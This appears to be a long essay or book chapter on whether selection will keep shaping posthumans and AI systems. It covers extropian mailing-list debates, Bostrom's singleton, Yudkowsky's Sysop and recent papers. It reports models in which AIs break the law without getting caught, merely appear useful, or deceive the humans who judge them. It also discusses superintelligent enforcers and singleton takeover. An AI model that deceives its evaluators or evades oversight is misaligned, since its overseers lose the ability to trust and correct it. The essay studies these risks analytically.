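Some members of the extropians' list doubted that competition would keep shaping minds that could rewrite themselves. An upload that noticed it was falling behind its competitors could decide to enjoy work more. It could also agree with all its copies to keep loving music, even if that put them at a disadvantage. Its values would then come from a decision rather than from its ancestors' success at multiplying. If posthumans could do this reliably, natural selection might no longer shape their values, and Bostrom's warning would then lose its main premise.

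### The conditions for selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection in 1970. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, labels them variation, retention and differential fitness. Individuals in a population have to differ, later ones have to resemble earlier ones, and some variants have to spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, sex, death or random mutation, so uploads could meet them as easily as animals do.

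An equation named after George Price gives the result when these conditions hold. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it for a population divided into types:

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*f*/*F*, *z*) + Σ *s*ₙ(*z*′ₙ − *z*ₙ)

*z* is any measurable trait, *f* is fitness and *F* is average fitness. The first term, the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring and negative if they leave fewer. In the second term, *z*′ₙ is the average trait among the offspring of type *n*, and *s*ₙ is that type's share of all offspring. A population's average trait therefore changes because some types multiply faster than others (selection) and because offspring differ from their parents (transmission).

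In animals, the transmission term mostly reflects random mutation. When minds design their own copies, the term also reflects deliberate redesign, which can produce large changes in either direction.

In the earlier example of a hundred uploads, half are music lovers who double every two years and half are workers who double every year. After two years there are 100 music lovers and 200 workers. If *z* is 1 for a music lover and 0 for a worker, its average is the music lovers' share.

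| What the uploads do when they copy themselves | Selection term | Transmission term | Music lovers' share after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make exact copies | −16.7 points | 0 | 33.3% |
| Give a quarter of the workers' copies a love of music | −16.7 points | +16.7 points | 50% |
| Remove the love of music from a quarter of the music lovers' copies | −16.7 points | −8.3 points | 25% |

Self-design can therefore cancel selection or reinforce it. But the selection term is the same in all three rows, and the balance in the second row lasts only while every worker cooperates. Suppose one upload in a million is a worker that refuses to redesign its copies, and its copies also refuse. Its line quadruples every two years, while the rest of the population triples. After about 96 years, the refusers make up half the population.

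### Can minds that choose their motives escape selection?

The list took up the question in September 1996, while trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. Dan Clemmensen, a member, suggested that each star system might end up with a single superintelligence, and that they might all conclude that star travel wasn't worthwhile. Hanson replied that what is worthwhile depends on what the decision-maker wants, so some process would have to make superintelligences everywhere almost indifferent to distant returns. He wrote that selection can make preferences converge, but that it seemed to favour the opposite preference.

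Clemmensen answered that a superintelligence would probably have conscious control of its own architecture. He imagined the first one as an experimenter with a workstation and some software, rapidly improving itself. Hanson pointed out that people, companies and nations can also change themselves rapidly, but that useful rapid change is much harder. He expected minds to differ unless some process pushed them towards conformity.

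Later that month they discussed patience. Clemmensen had suggested that minds that think very fast would heavily discount benefits centuries away. Hanson called discount rates "evolutionarily endogenous", meaning that selection shapes them too, and expected competition to make them track the rate of growth. If wealth can grow at 5 percent a year, an agent that discounts the future at 10 percent will spend its money rather than invest it, and fall behind. Hanson expected that as growth slowed, the remaining agents would care about an ever more distant future. Christiano later used much the same reasoning to argue that selection favours patience.

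The two men resumed the argument in July 1998, when Hanson presented his paper on interstellar colonization as a set of predictions about life after the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence was supposed to quickly surpass ours. Clemmensen found the paper well reasoned but thought Hanson assumed too much. He wrote that selection applies to populations and requires replication and mutation, while the only superintelligence that mattered to us was the one our own Singularity would produce. He added that Hanson had ignored a superintelligence's control over its own motivations.

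Hanson replied that this kind of control was not new. Cultures have long had much control over their motivations, because young people absorb the values around them and a culture can choose which values to teach. Yet selection has had a big effect on which cultures we now see. For example, a community that chooses to teach celibacy to all its children won't have grandchildren to inherit its values.

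This is a good answer to the claim that choosing one's motives is enough to escape selection, but not to Clemmensen's other claim, that a single mind is not a population. Hanson said he was puzzled by the idea of one grand entity with no replication or mutation in any of its parts, and asked whether it would use modules to deal with complexity. If it did, selection might act on the modules. Another argument that autumn was about whether a mind could prevent this.

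### Could a uniform order defend itself?

In July Eugene Leitl sided with Clemmensen. In a passage Hanson quoted, Leitl wrote that he was "not even sure Darwin still holds" among superintelligences. By November he was defending evolution against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought intelligence would supersede it. Yudkowsky concluded that he and Leitl were talking about incompatible worlds, so he set out their assumptions side by side.

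Yudkowsky summarised Leitl's world as one in which many entities with conflicting goals try to destroy or consume one another. In that world, evolution is nearly always the best way to make something robust, while designed systems are fragile because an attacker can bring down the whole by exploiting one part. Leitl's example was genetic programming, in which a computer breeds programs by trial and error. It could produce a compact word-recognition circuit that no human engineer would have built and that used undocumented electrical effects in the chip.

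Yudkowsky accepted that human designs are fragile, but he thought this was because people think slowly and can attend to only one thing at a time. He regarded evolution as a moderately clever way to use blind search, and wrote that superintelligences could "walk all over evolution". He also believed at the time that sufficiently intelligent minds would converge on the same goals, so he expected no competition. Even if superintelligences differed internally, one course of action might be so plainly the best that they would all take it, leaving no differences in behavior for selection to act on. He noted a possible objection, that being different might be useful in itself, as it is for organisms evading disease.

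Leitl thought a uniform order would be unstable. He wrote that humanity hadn't turned into neat rows of identical Eliezers and didn't control bacteria, flies or cockroaches. In a civilisation of clones, some part of one clone might "grow frisky" and spread through the rest like a brush fire.

Yudkowsky answered with a rough calculation. He argued that random errors can produce attacks whose complexity grows only with the logarithm of computing power, so the necessary defences grow just as slowly. For example, 10³⁰ random attempts will probably hit on a particular pattern of about 100 bits, and squaring the number of attempts to 10⁶⁰ only doubles that length to about 200 bits.

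That isn't fully reassuring, because an attack doesn't have to appear complete in one lucky accident. Selection can build it in stages, since a rogue process that copies itself slightly too often leaves more copies in which further errors can occur. The defences would have to catch such processes early. Yudkowsky also excluded deliberate attacks, because he didn't believe there would be any. His reply to Leitl therefore works only if minds converge on the same goals.

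### "Delicate complexity"

The same month, Hal Finney mentioned an artificial-life project in which trivial strategies kept taking over the simulated world, so its designers were adding special rules to keep it interesting. Bostrom (1998), in *Delicate complexity?*, took this as a warning that people may overestimate how likely the far future is to be complex, because they find simple outcomes boring and adjust their simulations until something more interesting happens.

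He then divided transhumanists into two camps. Anders Sandberg, Robin Hanson and perhaps Max More tended to think that trade-offs and diminishing returns would always let many strategies coexist. Yudkowsky, other "extreme singularians" and to some extent Bostrom himself thought that posthuman society might be brittle and easily collapse into some simple state. He expected this division to be one of the basic dimensions of transhumanist thinking.

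Yudkowsky replied within the hour that posthuman society would be either maximally complex or maximally simple. He argued that we wrongly think balance is normal because life can evolve only in the rare places where opposing forces nearly balance. It doesn't evolve in the cores of stars, where the forces are overwhelming.

Finney suggested that the ability to evolve had to evolve too. Early life may have used many systems of inheritance that worked for a while and then lost the properties that let them produce anything new. Only a system that maintained those properties could keep evolution going. If the Singularity brought a fundamentally different kind of evolution, he expected a simple strategy to dominate at first, and complexity to return much later, if at all. He also doubted whether reproduction, variation and selection would occur there at all.

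Hanson rejected the view Bostrom had ascribed to him. He said he wasn't sure how much complexity there would be in the long term, but he expected a good deal because things are complex now and he foresaw no change sudden enough to wipe that away. New systems also have to work with older ones, which encourages compatibility. His forecast rested on continuity, and he made no claim that nature contains checks and balances. Continuity gives much less assurance about the very distant future, where the argument about selection applies.

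Bostrom also remarked that a universe converted into one giant pleasure-machine might be simple without being boring for those inside it. Complexity is therefore not a reliable measure of value. If many kinds of unconscious machines persisted, those who expected many strategies to coexist would be right, but anyone who hoped for good lives would be disappointed.

### Seven conditions, one by one

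Yudkowsky and Perry Metzger argued about selection again in January 2004, on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had started for discussing advanced AI. Metzger compared getting rid of selection to getting rid of gravitation. He thought limited resources and competing actors that can pass on their characteristics were enough to produce selection. Yudkowsky replied with a longer list of conditions, and Metzger answered each one.

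| Yudkowsky's condition | Metzger's answer |
|---|---|
| Limited resources | Agreed |
| Frequent death, to free up resources | Many single-celled species have no definite lifespan and still evolve. Death will probably remain frequent anyway |
| Competing types with heritable characteristics | Any change at all creates them |
| Substantial variation in those characteristics | A little is enough at the start, and different experiences will add more |
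| Substantial variation in reproductive fitness | Slight advantages grow like compound interest |
| Correlation between the characteristics and fitness | Crucial for DNA, but less obviously an issue when minds design their descendants |
| Many generations | Breeders have transformed animals in about a dozen generations or fewer |

Metzger was right that selection does not require death. In the earlier example, the music lovers fell to 3 percent of the population in ten years even though no upload died. He was also right that small advantages add up if they last. His answer about correlation is the weakest. The selection term in the Price equation is a covariance, so there is no selection if no heritable trait correlates with fitness, however the descendants were designed. If Yudkowsky had shown that all superintelligences would design equally successful descendants, he would have won the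 argument on this point alone.

Yudkowsky also objected that selection uses up the variation it depends on. Metzger replied that he saw no sign of this in a world with billions of species. The Price equation partly supports both. If *z* is fitness, the selection term becomes the variance of fitness divided by its average, which can't be negative. So if offspring exactly resemble their parents, average fitness rises until the fittest of the original types makes up nearly the whole population, and then selection stops. Living things avoid this because mutation keeps producing new variants.

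Superintelligences might not allow any mutation. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion *intelligence or evolution* argues that error-correcting codes take few resources. If 0.001 percent more storage is enough to prevent every future copying error, a superintelligence has every reason to use it, since it doesn't want descendants that do something it would object to. This is a strong argument about a lineage that starts out uniform. But error correction wouldn't help the music lovers, because it only prevents new differences, and they already differed from the workers even though both groups copied themselves perfectly.

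Metzger cited Russian experiments in domesticating wild animals as evidence that selection can work quickly. But selection was fast in those experiments because intelligent beings directed it, choosing which animals would breed. That is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to a contest that nobody controls.

### A premise shared by the hope and the warning

More and Metzger expected evolution to continue. Bostrom's warning also depends on this, because his scenarios assume that selection will keep operating unless something stops it. If selection is as inescapable as gravitation, his warning is stronger. An extropian who believes this still has to explain why the minds that spread will be worth having.

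If superintelligences decide what their successors will be like and can make the decision last, natural selection will no longer shape them. Competition then won't weed out leisure or consciousness, but nobody can count on it to produce progress either. The outcome will depend on what the designers want. A designer who saw no point in consciousness could leave it out, with the same result as in Bostrom's first scenario.

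Hayek's argument about prices is one part of the extropian case that could still hold. It requires only that people know different things and want to coordinate their plans, so it would apply even to a population that never changed. It wouldn't apply in the world Yudkowsky described in 1998, where the minds all want the same thing and may not be separate individuals.

Hanson's view that frontier colonists could still be happy is consistent with continued selection. But the view depends on a judgement about what is valuable, which can't be derived from the strength of selection.

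### Are AI systems wild or domesticated?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, raised the question again in 2023, this time about artificial intelligence. He argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions. Developers make many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that succeed. Retention doesn't require copying, because the Price equation requires only some similarity between one version and the next. Many generations of AIs could also pass in minutes, compared with decades for a single human generation.

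Hendrycks expects selection to produce selfish AIs. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law. The second AI has more options and will tend to outperform the first, so other companies will copy it. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent such competition. Bostrom proposed a similar remedy for posthumans.

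In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most clearly Darwinian cases, small random variations pass from parents to offspring, and nobody chooses which survive. AI development differs on each count. Engineers make large changes with some idea of their effects, rival companies borrow one another's improvements, and people decide which systems to keep.

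The last difference matters most to their argument, and they illustrate it with dogs. Dogs vary, inherit their temperaments and differ in how many puppies they have. But people kill dogs that attack humans, or stop those dogs from breeding, and most breeds have become friendly. In the Price equation, the covariance between selfishness and fitness can be negative, as it usually has been in dogs. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. A domesticated population can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AIs for killing, just as people have bred dogs for fighting.

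Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, adds that fierce competition between companies needn't make their products aggressive. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers insist on safety. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that AI tends to become submissive and flattering because developers select it for usefulness. The main danger would then be chatbots that confirm people in unrealistic beliefs.

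But breeders and customers can select only for what they notice. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters". Plane crashes are widely reported, but people may never discover that an AI misleads its users. Hendrycks lists "appearing useful" as a trait that could spread alongside actual usefulness.

An experiment from October 2026 shows selection ruining a trait that the market did not reward. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave long multiplication and subtraction problems to twenty copies of a language model that differed only in their standing instructions. Each copy started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, every token of output (a short piece of text) cost one unit. An agent that wrote the initial average of 309 tokens lost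 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The experimenters replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, using the same model to write their instructions by revising those of a profitable agent.

After 25 rounds, average output had fallen to 160 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 37 percent to 10 percent. Agents that worked through the sums went bankrupt because they wrote more, although nothing in this market penalised accuracy. In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder. In a second market, where wrong answers cost 500 units and tokens were free, accuracy rose to 94 percent.

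A third group had no market, and the experimenters removed two agents at random each round. This isolates the transmission term, since no agent had an advantage. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent, but with only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. If the rise was real, rewriting improved accuracy by itself, and selection in the token market more than cancelled the improvement. Accuracy here corresponds to leisure in Bostrom's argument. But Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents about the payment rule or the bankruptcies. An upload that understood the rules could try to change them or make an agreement with the others.

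Selection can also favour some concern for others. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao model AI lineages that depend on human support. In their model, helping humans reduces an AI's immediate reproduction, but a lineage that mixes helpful and self-directed behaviour can grow faster in the long run than one with only either behaviour. If the help is too poorly targeted, selection favours no helping.

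Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that superintelligent AIs could be gravely dangerous if they went "feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. Even then, they think, such AIs might plan their own evolution by explicit criteria, no more blindly than human breeders do. Hanson's reply to Clemmensen applies here too. Each AI might plan carefully, but if many AIs had different criteria, nobody would have planned which criteria spread.

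### Selection among designers

Harris models programs that design their own successors. People control how much computing power each program's descendants receive, which is the program's fitness. The programs determine what their descendants are like. Average fitness then needn't rise. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness can decline to zero.

In the long run, a program's success depends on how fast its line of descendants grows. Suppose one program makes four copies of its successor, and later generations of its line multiply by 1.5 each time. Another makes only two, but its successors are better designers and their line triples each time. After ten generations the first program has about 150 descendants and the second about 39,000. Selection in this model favours programs whose descendants are good designers over those that only have more successors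 at first. This is consistent with Hanson's point that cultures are free to teach what they like but differ in how long the teaching lasts.

Harris also proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which can only make exact copies of itself. The locked copies preserve the success their line has already achieved, and the fittest of them eventually outgrow everything else.

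Harris then supposes that a program can gain computing power both by being capable and by deceiving the people who judge it, and that these advantages add up and evolve independently. Under the same two conditions, capability and deception both rise to their maximum. Boudry and Friederich had objected that the argument was circular, because an AI would deceive its breeders only if it was already selfish. In Harris's model, deception spreads without selfish motives because it gains programs computing power. He suggests judging programs by objective tests instead of human opinion, which would remove the reward for fooling people, though programs could still learn to exploit the tests.

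Deliberate design is much faster than selection, as Yudkowsky said, but it may aim at something other than growth. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three populations after a change in their environment. Members of the first inherit fixed behaviour, those of the second also pass on what they have learned, and those of the third generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. Each generation faces one of two situations, and only those who prepared for the right one reproduce. A lineage therefore does best by dividing its members between the two preparations in proportion to the odds. If the odds are 80 to 20, a lineage that divides its members evenly will typically be a tenth as large after about twelve generations as one that matches the odds.

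If learning is effective enough, the third population adapts fastest and the first slowest. But if members of the third population judge their variants by the wrong standard, generating more variants only leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection on actual results can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly.

Lo and Zhao present the wrong standard as a problem for AI safety. Uploads that designed their copies to keep loving music would be using a wrong standard in this sense, because they would be aiming at something other than growth. They could reach their goal quickly and keep to it for a long time, but any lineages that aimed at growth would slowly gain on them.

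## How could posthuman evolution be steered, and why by a single world order?

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considers two ways to keep lineages that aim only at growth from taking over. A society could prevent such minds from ever appearing, or it could remove the advantage they get from pursuing growth alone. He thinks prevention can't work by itself, and that only a power with no outside rivals could sustain the second approach.

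He dismisses the idea that fitter minds deserve to win. If a plague killed every mammal, the germ would have proved fitter, but hardly anyone would call that a good result.

### Keeping harmful variants from arising

Copying errors are the easier problem to solve, since an upload can check each copy before running it. Engineers could also encrypt a self-copying machine's instructions so that almost any random change would destroy the machine.

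But minds can change without any copying error. Uploads that exchange mental modules may end up with combinations whose behaviour nobody foresaw. Gaining a new mental ability, growing up or encountering a persuasive idea could turn a pianist into someone who wants only to multiply. To prevent such changes, a society might have to ban enhancement and experimentation and freeze its institutions. Bostrom calls such a world "fossilized" and finds it undesirable in itself, a view extropians would have shared.

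A perfect ban on new variants would also come too late, because some people alive today would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves, and give up leisure if that helped them spread. For prevention to work, these people would have to disappear from the population, and Bostrom sees no way to do this that is both practical and ethical. He still supports prevention as a supplement, such as laws against building powerful AIs whose goals are hostile to human values.

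### Changing what is fit

The other remedy is to accept that such minds will exist but to change what they can gain. Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes are part of the environment in which any social creature succeeds or fails. Cattle thieves, for example, do worse where people guard the herds. Bostrom rejects the charge that he wants to prop up the weak, because how a society is set up partly determines who is weak.

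He doesn't want to get rid of every mind without eudaemonic qualities. Many would be harmless, and some would be useful, as other species are to us. Unconscious robots that owned property might reduce the eudaemonic agents' share of wealth and still leave them richer. He cares about the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least keeping that total above zero.

A ban on renting out mental functions would be crude, since renting is often the most productive way to get work done. Bostrom prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Suppose the leisured type and its rivals each start with 1,000 units of wealth, and their wealth grows by 4 and 5 percent per period respectively. After one period they own 1,040 and 1,050. If a government then moves 5 units, or half a percent of the rivals' starting wealth, from the rivals to the leisured type, both own 1,045. Both have grown by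 4.5 percent, so neither is gaining on the other.

The government doesn't need to know the difference in growth rates exactly. Let it tax the faster type's wealth at a fixed rate *t* in every period and give the proceeds to the leisured type, whose share of all wealth is *s*. The subsidy adds *t*(1 − *s*)/*s* to the leisured type's growth rate. The shares stop changing when both types grow equally fast:

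5% − *t* = 4% + *t*(1 − *s*)/*s*, which gives *s* = *t*/1%.

A tax of 0.5 percent therefore keeps the leisured type's share of all wealth at half, and a tax of 0.1 percent keeps it at a tenth. If a government sets the rate too low, the leisured population is smaller than intended but doesn't disappear.

### Why a local power would fall behind

The tax has a price, because it keeps wealth in the hands of people who grow it more slowly. Suppose a neighbouring power consists entirely of fitness-maximizers and taxes nobody. It grows at 5 percent while the taxing power grows at 4.5. The taxing power's size relative to its neighbour halves after *n* periods, where

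(1.045/1.05)^*n* = 1/2,

which gives an *n* of about 145. If a period is a week, that is less than three years. After about 965 periods the taxing power is a hundredth of its neighbour's size.

| Tax on the faster type per period | Leisured type's share at home | Growth of the taxing power | Periods until its relative size halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% | 4.5% | about 145 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 4.9% | about 730 |
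| 0.01% | 1% | 4.99% | about 7,300 |

The tax has stopped selection among the power's inhabitants, but selection now acts between powers. Bostrom expects powers that protect leisure to become marginal, die out or drop the policy. They might drop it long before anyone overtook them, because they could see it coming. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, since it has no competitors.

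The last row of the table gives some reason to doubt the word "only". A power that protected a small leisured minority would fall behind so slowly that the race for territory might end before the gap became large. If territory were also easy to defend, the power could keep what it had. Bostrom would answer that the rest of the universe would still be wasted.

The word "singleton" also covers a wide range of arrangements. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, requires that a singleton be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A government of the whole Earth wouldn't qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. A world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a lasting alliance of the leading powers could qualify. Even a moral code might qualify. It could require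 its followers to favour one another in their dealings, and once enough people followed it and could recognise each other, joining would benefit even those who disliked it. Independent states that reached a binding and enforceable agreement on how to tax fitness-maximizers would thus have formed a singleton.

Distance makes enforcement harder. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could give every colonist it sends out a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, including a law to pass that desire on. As technology improved, the colonists would check their offspring more strictly, and the chance of a defection would approach zero. This is prevention again, but it fixes only one desire and leaves everything else free to vary. A falling chance is not enough if the number of colonists rises as fast. A million colonists, each with a one-in-a-million chance of defecting, produce one defector on average,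 the same as a thousand colonists with a one-in-a-thousand chance each. Bostrom adds that a singleton could put off settling space until its methods were good enough. By the same reasoning, people who want a singleton have to form it before anyone else's colonists leave.

### A "noncoercive world government"

Six years before the paper appeared, Bostrom was trying out the idea of a singleton on the extropians' list. On 22 November 1998 he admitted that he was still looking for a really good definition. He wrote that a singleton might contain many independent minds, and that the concept had more to do with efficiency on a global scale than with having a single mind. He thought the race in Hanson's model of space colonization was incompatible with a singleton because it would waste so much. The concept didn't specify what a singleton would be efficient at, but its goal might be to let humans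 and posthumans pursue their own goals without coercion.

Peter McCluskey thought "noncoercive world government" was the right name for what Bostrom was proposing. He suggested that if the words sounded odd together, it was probably because satisfying all of Bostrom's desires would be difficult. Bostrom replied that freedom from coercion doesn't mean getting everything you want. If people were uploads, he said, a singleton could make it physically impossible for them to injure or steal from one another, or for one group to forcibly stop another from forming its own community.

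Hanson thought Bostrom was talking about what economists call Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can become better off unless somebody else becomes worse off. One could then describe the whole system as optimizing something, instead of having to describe it as a set of agents in conflict.

Hanson's translation fits the waste in a colonization race very well but fits the loss of leisure badly. The hundred uploads in the earlier example all respected property, and the music lovers' share still dwindled. Each step of that decline could have been Pareto optimal, because any help for the music lovers would have made the workers worse off.

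Bostrom's upload world of 1998 has the same limitation. Its inhabitants can't rob or hurt each other, but nothing protects a type that grows more slowly. The tax he proposed in 2004 would protect that type, but the workers would have to pay it whether they agreed or not. So McCluskey's remark was more apt than it may have looked. A singleton can limit itself to preventing force, but if it is to make sure that eudaemonic agents keep a place in the world, it will probably have to coerce somebody.

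### Yudkowsky's Sysop

Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky defended a more specific proposal on the list. A superintelligent AI would enforce a few basic rules throughout the Solar System and otherwise leave people alone. He called this AI the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a shared computer.

In March 2000 Yudkowsky argued about it with a member called den Otter, who wanted to upload himself and answer to nobody. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine a thousand people with the same plan. If attackers had the advantage, the thousand would fight until one was left with everything. But a thousand times as much matter wouldn't give the winner a thousand times as much fun, so all of them would do better to agree on a peace treaty. They couldn't trust each other to enforce it, but they could build a Sysop that kept them from harming one another and divided resources equally. The next day, Yudkowsky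 put den Otter's chance of winning such a fight at 0.1 percent and said that even a Sysop with only a 30 percent chance of working would be better. The 0.1 percent comes from assuming a thousand equal fighters. The 30 percent was a guess, and a Sysop that failed could be worse for the other 999 than no Sysop.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, added two reasons why a collection of independent communities, each run by its own AI, wouldn't be good enough. If attack is easier than defence, one of the communities will sooner or later attack another. If defence is easier, a ruler could create and torture trillions of minds, and nobody outside could intervene. The second reason also counts against relying on defence to protect leisure, because defences that protect people at leisure from fitness-maximizers would protect a torturer just as well.

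The Sysop would be hard to notice. In Yudkowsky's illustration, you could do as you liked with your own matter until you tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house, and then you would get an error message. Each of the six billion people then alive could have an equal share of the Solar System. To keep people from copying themselves into poverty within seconds, he suggested in a footnote that you would have to hand over a minimum living space before creating a new citizen, perhaps enough computing power to run at full speed until the universe ended.

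Suppose your share of matter amounts to 1,024 living spaces and you double your numbers every week, starting from one. After ten weeks you have to stop, unless you can buy matter from somebody else. Your copying has taken nothing from your neighbours, and a music lover next door who never copied herself still owns as much as she did. This rule removes most of the advantage of fast copying without mentioning music or consciousness. Fitness then depends on acquiring more matter, from other owners or other stars.

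### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky expected that a well-meaning superintelligence would choose the Sysop's rules. By 2004 he was more worried that the first programmers would make their own mistakes permanent. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It should then act where those wishes agree.

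Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. The harder cases involve wishes that Fred would recognise only after years of learning and argument. For these, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, and to stop safely instead of guessing if people's wishes were too chaotic to predict.

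He also liked the idea of a few background rules that people could learn and understand, and that left the details of individual lives alone. This would look much like the Sysop. But while writing the essay, he decided that these rules were only his guess about what would make a pleasant place to live. The AI's first task was to find out what rules, if any, people would want, and it might replace itself with something else.

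Bostrom's singleton is meant to keep eudaemonic agents from being outcompeted, and the Sysop is meant to prevent aggression and abuse. An AI that followed humanity's extrapolated wishes would do either of these only if people turned out to want it. For example, it would tax fitness-maximizers if most people would, on reflection, prefer that.

Yudkowsky considered having the AI extrapolate each person's wishes separately and let everyone go their own way, as a libertarian might suggest. He thought this might be a good outcome but a bad starting point. A collective process could decide to hand all power to individuals. If the programmers started with separate individuals, they would have to decide who counted as an individual and how individuals could affect each other, and nobody could later correct their mistakes.

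### Could an enforcer know enough?

Extropians had learned from Hayek to ask how any central authority could know enough to do its job. In September 2000 Eugene Leitl asked how many operations the Sysop would need to examine every possible course of society and pick the best. Yudkowsky answered that he had never proposed such a search, and that the Sysop would be friendly and protect individual rights rather than try to create the best possible world. On predicting long-term effects, he said that people manage to cross the street without being hit by cars.

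In August 2001 Sandberg made the objection more carefully. He called the Sysop an enlightened despot in a science-fiction setting, and he argued that such despots fail because they need accurate information about everyone's preferences. The AI would have to process about as much information as all of society, and it would have to grow whenever anything else became more complex. Either growth would have to stop or society would spend most of its resources monitoring itself. He added that there are probably threats that no finite computation can identify in advance. A Sysop could either tolerate these threats or confine everyone to the small range of things it could check.

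Brian Atkins, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, compared the Sysop to the American constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it. He thought the Sysop needed to be only as intelligent as the most intelligent mind it supervised. It could remember what it had already checked and send copies of itself wherever they were needed.

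If one monitor can watch nine minds, monitoring takes a tenth of all computing power however large society grows, so Atkins is right that it needn't take a growing share. But this assumes the monitors can judge each mind separately. Ten minds form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. If danger can come from any combination of minds, Sandberg's worry still applies. His point about unpredictable threats is a less serious objection. An operating system can't predict everything a program will do, but it can still block a forbidden operation when the program attempts it. The Sysop could work the same way if it were fast enough to stop an attack already under way.

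Sandberg's alternative was a society that is always growing and changing, in which disasters happen and countermeasures emerge. He admitted that this was messy and hard to analyse. Atkins was unwilling to take that risk when six billion people might each have enormous power. Their disagreement depends largely on how often a disaster would be too big for anyone to recover from, which neither of them estimated.

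The knowledge problem is worse for Bostrom's tax than for the Sysop. An enforcer needs to know who owns what to stop a theft, but to subsidise eudaemonic minds it needs to know which minds are eudaemonic, and every other mind has a reason to pass for one. A network of unconscious modules could hire an actor module to talk movingly about music and collect the subsidy. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so the enforcer couldn't fill the gap with the local knowledge of people like Hayek's shippers and estate agents. Bostrom's proposal to tax the renting of mental functions avoids part of the difficulty, since an inspector could check who rents what, but a mind that rents nothing may also be unconscious.

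### Could anyone undo it?

Den Otter asked who would monitor the Sysop, and how members of the list would react if a government offered everybody a chip implant that corrected their behaviour so they couldn't hurt each other. Yudkowsky replied that they would be right to object, because humans evolved to be corruptible and governments have a terrible record. He argued that an AI wouldn't have inherited this weakness and would be no more likely to abuse power than a robot would be to lust after women. He had considered giving the programmers an override, but decided against it because he thought the anxiety it caused would do more harm than not having one.

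This answers the fear that an AI would be corrupted as human rulers are, but it doesn't show that the AI would start with the right aims. An incorruptible enforcer with a slightly mistaken idea of harm could go on enforcing the mistake for ever. Jim Fehlinger raised a related worry in March 2001, that for ever is a very long time in which to go wrong. He asked whether someone could leave the Sysop behind, alone or with a friend, or whether everyone could agree to abandon it. Yudkowsky wrote that a failing Sysop would recognise this and give up the role, and that people could then leave. He didn't say whether they could leave while it was working. The torturer behind the walls is a reason not to let them, but More accepted strict communities only if their members were free to leave.

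Bostrom states the danger of a singleton more plainly than most of his critics did. States can turn bad, but if a singleton turns bad, the whole civilisation does. A badly run state may be overtaken or invaded. Its people can emigrate, better technology can reach it from abroad, and its reformers can point to happier countries. None of these could correct a bad singleton, which could last for ever if surveillance and mind control became good enough.

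He replies that a good singleton might deliberately keep many different societies going inside it, so that people could still compare them and move. It could allow experiments, because it could still step in later if one of them threatened its constitution. It also needn't interfere in small matters or expand its own powers, as large bureaucracies tend to do. These replies describe a good singleton but give no assurance that the one we got would be good. A singleton is safe from selection because it has no outside rivals, but outside rivals also usually limit the damage a bad government can do.

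At the end of his paper, Bostrom concedes that creating a singleton may raise the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. He therefore says it is a separate question which policies make sense now, even if a singleton turns out to be the only way to avoid catastrophe. If evolution were unlikely to end in disaster by default, and a permanent tyranny were more likely, his reasoning would count against a singleton. He gives no figure for either probability.

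A singleton may form whether or not anyone wants one, and Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that one will. He points to the long progression from bands of hunters to chiefdoms, states and international organisations. But he accepts that cryptography might make a centralised singleton harder to establish, and many people on the extropians' list had been working towards roughly that outcome.

### Are minimal rules already steering?

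In December 2001 Damien Broderick, an Australian writer on the list, said he found the idea of a Sysop rather offensive under any name. Yudkowsky thought people recoiled because they imagined a tribal chief. He asked what difference it would make whether an AI stopped you from hurting someone, the rules of an unconscious operating system didn't allow it, or a superintelligence had long ago adjusted the laws of physics to prevent it. One difference is that an AI can change its mind. Yudkowsky had relied on this when he told Fehlinger that a failing Sysop would step down, so he couldn't also assume that the Sysop would be as fixed as a law of physics.

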